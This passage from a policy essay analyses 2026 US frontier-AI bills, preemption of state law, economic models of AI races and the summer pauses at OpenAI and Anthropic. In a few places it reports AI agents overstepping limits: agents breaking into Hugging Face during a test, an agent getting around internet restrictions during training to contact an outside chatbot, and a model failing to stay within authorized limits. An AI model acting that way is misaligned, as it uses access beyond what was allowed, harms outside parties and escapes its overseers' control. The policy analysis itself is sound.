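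Anyone who defied an order would owe up to $10 million a day. B's early release earns it about $6.7 million a day, so obeying would be cheaper. The government would hardly need to detect the violation, since the order would already name B's model. An executive who willfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

The outcome then depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". On a broad reading, a model that already gives real help with a biological weapon presents such a risk today, whether or not anyone is planning an attack. B's lawyers would argue that "imminent" must mean more than that, because otherwise it would add nothing. If the courts agreed, B could keep selling a model that its assessor considered inadequately protected, as long as no attack seemed close.

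Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a model, whereas the House bill lets the commerce secretary act first. Getting a judge's approval takes longer, and B needs only three months. But the secretary serves the president, and an order against one company would greatly benefit its competitors. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a developer from being singled out for political reasons. The House bill instead addresses this risk by requiring written reasons, notice to Congress and eventual court review, and by barring the president and every other federal agency from stopping a model on the same grounds by any other route.

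#### Would the bills have covered Hugging Face?

Under the FRONTIER Act, unlike SB 53, a loss of control over a frontier model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. The federal bill also covers unreleased models and gives developers 72 hours after learning of an incident to report it. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack to the government. However, the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company might argue that agents following a test's instructions too well were still under control.

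Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack started in a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it at all.

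The revenue threshold might also exclude B's new model, because a covered system must have earned at least $500 million in the previous year and a newly released model has earned nothing. The bill could still cover B if "system" means a whole product line, such as a chatbot. Even then, the department could order a shutdown only after an incident, so the bill would not stop B from releasing three months before A. It would make the consequences of a disaster worse for B, which would face penalties of up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order.

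#### The Senate's duty of care

Senate negotiators considered requiring developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could have asked a company for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The requirement resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, but California would usually have tested a company's care in court after a disaster. Under the Senate idea, an official could have asked B to justify its filter before releasing the model, and B would have found it awkward to explain why A had held a similar one.

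The talks had stalled by the end of September. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said he was frustrated that the two parties still hadn't agreed on a bill. He had been working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. In September they introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Under the pause, no domestic developer could take A's customers while A waited, but the country would use up its lead over foreign developers faster than under any of the other proposals.

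#### An accord no court can enforce

On 29 September, the day Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled, the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. All signatories accept the same commitments, which gives the accord one advantage over a promise that A makes alone. But no court can enforce the commitments. If B breaks one, A can only complain or break it too. The commitments also don't apply to companies that didn't sign.

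An accord can take effect immediately, while a statute may take years. An accord may also be enough for precautions that impose little burden, since B has no strong reason to cheat on those. It is least reliable for a burdensome delay, because B then gains most by breaking its word. All the federal bills would give the government some way to penalize a developer, but only the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model before anything goes wrong.

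#### What would happen to state law

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and assessments, or incident reports. Unlike the June draft, it has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue.

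The bill's timing would leave the kind of gap that the Institute for Security and Technology had warned about. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, it would displace state laws immediately, because it sets no later date for doing so. Developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start, but large developers would have until January 2028 to publish their frameworks and arrange audits. If Commerce licensed the first assessor that same month, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to hire one. B could therefore go two years without any outside judgement of its safeguards, and no state could shorten that period.

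Congress could close the gap with one sentence that kept each state duty in force until the matching federal duty began.

### Do the large companies want to burden small ones?

Critics close to the White House argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, AFP reported. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. In September 2026 Vice President JD Vance said he was uneasy because the frontier companies themselves were asking for the rules, according to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

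A company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose company A sells $10 billion worth of AI services a year and a newcomer, N, sells $150 million. A new law costs each of them $30 million a year for lawyers, audits and paperwork, which is 0.3 percent of A's sales and 20 percent of N's. If N closes and half its customers move to A, A gains $75 million in sales. If 60 cents of each extra dollar is profit, A earns $45 million more and pays $30 million for the law, for a net gain of $15 million, even if the law does not make AI safer.

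This requires the law to apply to N, but supporters of the federal proposals can reply that it would not. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had spent less than $1 billion on AI in three years would have no duties unless it trained a model above 10^26 operations, and then it would only have to publish basic reports on its new models and disclose serious incidents. Only companies at the highest level would have to hire a licensed assessor. A firm like N would gain a small advantage over A. Anthropic's thresholds would also exempt such a firm, and Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and not to open models as such.

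Amuse on X accepted that the bill's levels protect the smallest companies and made a better argument about the supply of assessors. If only a few organizations qualify as assessors, developers may have to wait, and the established companies could already have those assessors under contract. Suppose there are three licensed assessors, each able to handle two developers, and six companies have taken all the places. A seventh company that has grown quickly enough to reach the highest level would have 90 days to find an assessor, but none would have room.

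The newsletter overstates what the bill requires when it treats an assessment as a condition of competing. The seventh company could keep releasing models while it looked for an assessor, but it would be violating the act and could owe as much as $1 million a day. If the wait lasted nine months, the penalties could reach about $270 million, for a company whose revenue might have averaged only $1.7 billion a year. The attorney general might not seek the maximum from a company that had tried to comply, but its investors could not be sure of that.

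The bill has some protection against this. The duty to hire an assessor begins only a year after Commerce licenses one that can take on work. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many assessors there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. Amuse on X called this review useful but late, because it would describe a shortage without relieving it. It suggested that Congress make assessors publish their waiting times, let developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another, and suspend the fines for any developer that had applied everywhere and found no free place.

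Too many assessors could cause the opposite problem, since a developer might choose the most lenient one. The threat of losing a license would discourage leniency. Lawsuits from disaster victims would too, but the bill would protect licensed assessors from nearly all of them.

#### Evidence of motive

It is hard to infer a company's motive from its support for a law, because a cautious company and a predatory one may want many of the same things. Both would want the law to cover a close rival with little revenue, as Anthropic's spending test would. Anthropic could want that test because such a rival could release a dangerous model or because the rival could take its customers.

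A company that wants protection from competition gains from low thresholds, expensive licenses and limits on open models, because these burden developers far behind the frontier. A company that only wants to stop losing ground when it is careful has no need to burden those developers, since they can't take its customers during a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic do fairly well on this test, since both have publicly asked for high thresholds. Their private requests to legislators would be better evidence. If either had lobbied for a lower threshold while publicly calling for a high one, that would strongly support the accusation that it wants protection from competition.

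Another test is whether a company accepts a rule that burdens it more than its rivals. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations counts somewhat in its favour, though its rivals might have had more to change. OpenAI opposed those evaluations, and its June plan would have prevented the government from blocking a release. OpenAI seems more to have been protecting its freedom to release than trying to keep competitors out, because a strict licensing system would have kept them out more effectively.

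The most revealing evidence would come after a law passed. If small developers kept entering the market and large ones delayed more releases over safety problems, the law would be working as its supporters promised. If fewer small developers entered and release schedules stayed the same, the critics would have been right about its effect, whatever the companies had intended. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would measure neither, because under the bill it would study the market for assessors, not the market for models.

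### Early December: a Democratic Congress and an unfinished bill

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure combines two issues, so many of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about biological weapons.

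President Trump can veto any bill the new Congress passes. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to reach those totals. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. A frontier safety law will therefore need some Republican support even after January.

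This makes Obernolte's position important. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. The new version would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. The July text had 11 cosponsors from both parties, and it is unclear how many of its Republican cosponsors would support letting states keep more protective laws.

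A floor would remove the danger of a weak federal ceiling, but it would also give up some of the uniformity the industry wanted in return for accepting federal duties. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, said on 1 December the question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). National uniformity matters less for the penalty for caution than he suggested, because a stricter state law would apply to A and B alike. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill had died in February, was willing to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but wanted the states to keep issues such as children's safety and fraud.

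Someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Deadlines for reporting incidents are easy to compare. New York's 72 hours would match the July bill, and California's usual 15 days would be weaker. The evaluations proposed in Massachusetts are harder to rank against the federal assessments. The Massachusetts evaluations would take place at least every 120 days. The federal assessments could be six months apart, but licensed assessors would conduct them, and they could lead to a stop order. If Congress doesn't name an official to decide, developers and states will probably ask the courts to do it.

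Few of these proposals had much chance of becoming law before the old Congress ended on 3 January. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House could vote on a package of AI bills in December. But his co-author was now rewriting the main safety bill, and the Senate had no agreed counterpart. Lieu still wanted to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in December, but it was still in committee. His election as chair of the House Democratic caucus gave him more influence over the next Congress than over this one. He was also drafting a bill to set minimum federal requirements for testing, auditing and disclosure.

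The AI measure most likely to pass was a limit on selling advanced chips to China, which members of both parties wanted to attach to the yearly defense bill. The House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both supported the idea. Such limits would not require anything of A or B, though they might preserve some of the country's lead, which a later law could draw on. Legislators would have to reintroduce every unfinished bill in January. The new members would include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November, and has proposed federal safety standards with independent checks and fines.

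## How large the penalty for caution is, and what a US law leaves of it

The case for a common rule assumes that competition makes developers less careful, but there is little direct evidence for this. Two researchers have had people play an AI race for money, and economists have calculated how strong the pressure would be under particular assumptions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their work, which gives a first, rough idea of how much a developer loses by pausing.

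### A race played for a few pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Han had also worked on the 2019 model with the "dilemma zone". Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half. They also earned a small payment each round:

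| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

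Racing left both players worse off when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose unsafe could expect 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

Participants still chose the unsafe option 58 percent of the time from the second round on. The figure was 64 percent in the low-risk group and 56 percent in each of the other two. The researchers found no measurable difference in caution between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, though they had predicted more caution at 90 percent. Participants' general willingness to gamble, tested beforehand, didn't predict their choices.

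The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from an exploratory analysis done after these predictions failed. In one version, when both players had just chosen safe, each further step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

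The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Even this link narrowly missed statistical significance in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that people match a rival's carelessness. It can't show how much carelessness competition causes, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group that played alone, or one in which both players paid a fine for unsafe choices, would have been more useful to legislators. Participants also put only themselves at risk. Companies differ from them too, because they have lawyers, reputations to protect and more than 20 minutes to make a decision.

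One feature of the game does apply to companies. A player who chose unsafe once and safe from then on would beat an always-safe rival by half a step, at very little risk. A law that caught only blatant haste would still let companies gain this kind of small advantage.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

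A firm can rationally stay in a race that it expects to leave it worse off, because dropping out wouldn't protect it from a disaster caused by a rival. Suppose five firms are racing, each would lose 100 in a disaster, and the prize for winning safely is 50. With all five in the race, the chance of disaster is 20 percent. Each firm expects to lose 20 from disaster and gain 8 from its 16 percent chance of winning safely, for a total of −12. If one firm drops out and the risk falls only to 18 percent, that firm expects −18. So each stays in, although all five would be better off at zero if nobody raced.

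Bueno de Mesquita said this could explain why AI companies ask for rules that bind the whole industry, according to an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. The account also reports that if one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. If they slowed down enough, a law would add little to one company's promise.

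In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the penalty for caution using a model in which three labs each decide what share of their computing to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs spend half their computing on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimates from data.

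Going slower gives safety research more time, so protections are better by the time AI reaches each dangerous level of capability. But it also means spending longer at each level. With Gan's numbers, the better protection outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces the danger.

Gan then asks how much risk one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He calls this the hurdle, and it has three parts:

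- **Discounting.** Money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25 percent less, so the month must remove at least that much risk.
- **Harm to others.** Each of the three labs counts only its own third of the danger it adds. The month must therefore remove three times as much risk, which adds 0.50 percent.
- **The contest.** A lab that arrives later is less likely to win the market, which adds 7.5 percent.

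With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a contest of strength k, and a prize that makes up a share π of everything the labs have at stake, the hurdle is

N × r + k × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

At this value of k, each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three labs were level.

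If a common rule sets the same pace for all three labs, they arrive together and their odds of winning don't change. Whoever sets the rule also counts the danger to all three. That leaves only the 0.25 percent penalty for discounting.

| | Computing spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't help them win | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
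| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule without a limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab adopts the slowest pace, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. One careful lab achieves about 27 percent of what the common rule would. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors would expect the rivals to slow down, but they don't slow nearly enough to match the effect of the common rule. Gan also finds that when the prize is small compared with the labs' other interests, rivals can respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

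Gan's 7.5 percent for the contest is a remainder, not a measurement of the penalty for caution. He assumed that labs spend half their computing on research, worked out what hurdle would make this their best choice, and attributed to the contest whatever the other two parts didn't explain. If labs race for some other reason, such as underestimating the danger, his method would still attribute the effect to the contest.

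The result also depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, and the contest accounts for a little over half of it. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, can explain why labs would race at the assumed speed. The calculation leaves out customers' payments during the period, so it can't be used to estimate what company A loses by delaying one release for three months.

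A uniform rule could in principle remove both the contest between labs and the harm they do one another, which together account for 8 of the 8.25 percentage points, but it would have to limit the pace of research itself. Gan finds that the White House Accord, with its voluntary controls and audits, would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised the share of computing it uses for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If the labs also kept to a common pace instead of putting all their remaining computing into capability research, it would fall to 4 percent.

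Gan's reasoning applies equally to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Unlike the accord, these laws bind every covered developer, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

He finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every lab to publish its discoveries immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and each lab would bear the full danger its work created. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

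### When two companies might slow down without a law

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would restrain themselves. Each firm can develop its technology at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, g, below that maximum. There is no danger unless a firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. If that happens, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

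The firms can race, meaning that both always develop at full speed. Or they can pace themselves, so that the leader waits for its rival and both then advance only as fast as safety does. Call the danger of racing h, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit a, and the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it b. Two thresholds decide what happens:

(1 − g) × (a − b) and (1 − g) × a

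If g = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1, the thresholds for h are 0.5 and 1. When h is below 0.5, the firms race because both expect to earn more that way, even after allowing for the risk of a disaster. When h is above 1, the firms do not race permanently, because the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Between the thresholds, either outcome can last, because each firm will pace itself if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. Both earn more when both pace themselves, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down.

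At intermediate levels of danger, a law may only need to assure each firm that the other will wait, as with Schelling's drivers. At low levels, it would only constrain the firms, though this model too leaves out harm to the public.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and a firm can hide a new system for six months before releasing it. If the firm secretly races while its rival keeps to the agreed pace, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. In the middle range, restraint generally lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. Similarly, an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), found that firms push a dangerous technology further when they take longer to learn about each other's progress.

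They suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies, like those Amodei promised in September, could shorten the delay. But the effect depends on rivals learning what the evaluators see. SB 53's summaries of internal risks are confidential, so they don't reassure competitors.

"Racing to the Precipice" is less favourable to openness, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to take fewer precautions. In that model, each team chooses its precautions only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch and respond, so a firm that cheats can expect its rival to start racing too. Openness therefore helps most when companies can still change course after learning what a rival is doing.

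### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, both leading companies stopped some of their work.

| | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | training that prepared its latest models for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | until 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | its riskier training environments, along with outside cybersecurity tests | several weeks for the training environments |
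| OpenAI, by 25 September | all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | no new date reported |

The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

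No law required any of this. SB 53 may have influenced OpenAI somewhat, because in August the company said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and its framework promised extra safeguards at that level. But the law's small fine is unlikely to have been the main reason. The company had just learned that its own systems could attack outsiders without its knowledge.

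If caution carries a heavy penalty, it should eventually show up in sales, investment or the quality of a company's models compared with its rivals'. There was little sign of it by the end of September. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion; a mid-August report had put it above $40 billion. The figures are uncertain and may not measure quite the same thing, but they show no sign that customers were leaving in large numbers. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March.

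OpenAI lost ground in one ranking. On 7 September its GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on an index of model performance by the research firm Artificial Analysis, with 53 points each. By 29 September Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Shelving the model can't have caused this, because OpenAI hadn't planned to release it until October. The model might have closed the gap after that, so shelving it may have kept OpenAI behind for longer.

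Anthropic's pause is even harder to detect from outside. The company released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing the pause and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

These events can be read as evidence that caution hurts the companies' business less than they claim. Two rivals that describe their competition as intense each stopped valuable work without a law or formal agreement requiring it, and neither suffered obvious commercial damage. This is possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can choose restraint for themselves once the danger looks great enough. On this reading, a company that says it can't spare two weeks for extra testing deserves some scepticism.

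On another reading, short pauses after a public scandal are weak evidence about longer ones in ordinary times. Customers and legislators were watching after the attack, and carrying on as normal could have hurt OpenAI more than stopping. Both companies held back in the same summer, so neither was clearly being careful alone. They also kept selling their existing models, and neither August pause kept a finished product off the market for three months, as company A's delay does.

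The second reading fits the August pauses better. They count against the claim that no company can ever slow down alone, but they don't show how much a company would lose by delaying for several months. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because it feared having to stop for longer, perhaps for years. GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while its main rival was ahead. Any lost sales would appear over the following months, but they would be hard to separate from the effect of Anthropic's stronger models.

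### How much of a lead a common delay uses up

As in the earlier example with three American companies, a common stop uses up some of the country's lead over developers beyond the law's reach. If the nearest such rival is L months behind and the stop lasts d months, the remaining lead is

L − d

American developers stay ahead as long as d is smaller than L. If they slow down instead of stopping, they use up the lead more gradually. At three-quarters speed, they lose one month of lead every four months.

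How much of the American lead survives depends largely on whether the law delays releases or development. Suppose L is eight months and American companies each finish three models a year. If a law makes them hold each finished model for two months but lets them keep training the next, every release comes two months later. Their products then stay six months ahead of the foreign rival's instead of eight, and their unreleased technology is as far ahead as before. But if the law makes them stop all development for two months for each model, they lose six months of lead in the first year and fall behind during the second.

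This assumes that the foreign rival's speed doesn't depend on American companies. If the rival learns partly from the models they release, a delay slows it down too. If such learning accounted for half its progress, a three-month stop in both development and releases would shorten the American lead by only about a month and a half.

The formula requires an estimate of L, usually made by comparing test scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer whose best model scores seven points below the best score is six months behind. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in May that the length of task AI systems can complete fairly reliably was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, the systems of a rival 4.2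 months behind could handle tasks only half as long.

Conversions like these are rough because progress comes in jumps. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi said its openly published model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, about seven points below the best American models of early September. Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, widened the gap to about 12 points, and a single Chinese release could narrow it just as quickly.

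Test scores also cover only published models. Both American and Chinese companies may have much stronger models that they haven't released. A developer can trail by eight months on average but by only two months in the ability most relevant to a law, such as finding weaknesses in software. For a legislator deciding how long a delay the country can tolerate, the smallest plausible gap is a safer guide than the average.

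Even a comfortable lead allows much less delay than Gan's common rule would impose. That rule stretches an 18-month period by 51 months, to 69. In his scenario, a delay of about four months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent, and one of nearly ten months reduces it to 53 percent. A country with an eight-month lead could therefore get less than a third of the rule's full benefit before its rival caught up. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this calculation. To get most of the benefit, American legislators would need those rivals to slow down too, and only the rivals' own governments could make them.

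### Do state rules help China?

OpenAI warned in 2025 that Chinese companies would gain from inconsistent state rules. This is a weak argument against the laws passed so far, because they don't make developers wait. If L is several months, even the evaluations proposed in Massachusetts would use up little of it.

The China argument has more force against a rule that would make developers much more cautious. A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, could delay an American product for months. Supporters of strict rules therefore can't dismiss the argument just because its proponents exaggerate the effect of SB 53.

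One reply is that the law covers foreign developers too. SB 53 doesn't exempt companies based abroad, and Wiener read SB 1047 the same way. On this view, a Chinese company that sells its AI to Americans must meet the same duties as A and B or give up those customers. Xiaomi, which sells phones and cars, would easily exceed SB 53's revenue threshold, since the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies. Coverage would then depend on whether its AI was trained using more than 10^26 operations.

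This is a good answer to the worry about losing American customers to a company that ignores the rules, if the state can enforce them. Enforcement is doubtful against a company with no staff or property in the United States, since the attorney general might win a fine and never collect it. The answer also doesn't help A with customers in Europe or Asia, who can buy from a Chinese developer during the delay regardless of American law.

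A US law does least to reduce the penalty for caution when competing models are openly published. If a Chinese developer puts a model online, an American business can run it on its own computers. SB 53 puts its duties on the developer that trained the model, not on the business that uses it. The Chinese developer might be breaking the law by publishing no safety framework, but its model would remain available to a cautious American developer's customers.

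The reply also doesn't address the fear that China will take the technical lead. A Chinese company that lost every American customer would have less money for research, but it could keep developing its models while American companies waited. Equal duties for everyone who sells in the United States can protect A's sales there but can't stop L from shrinking.
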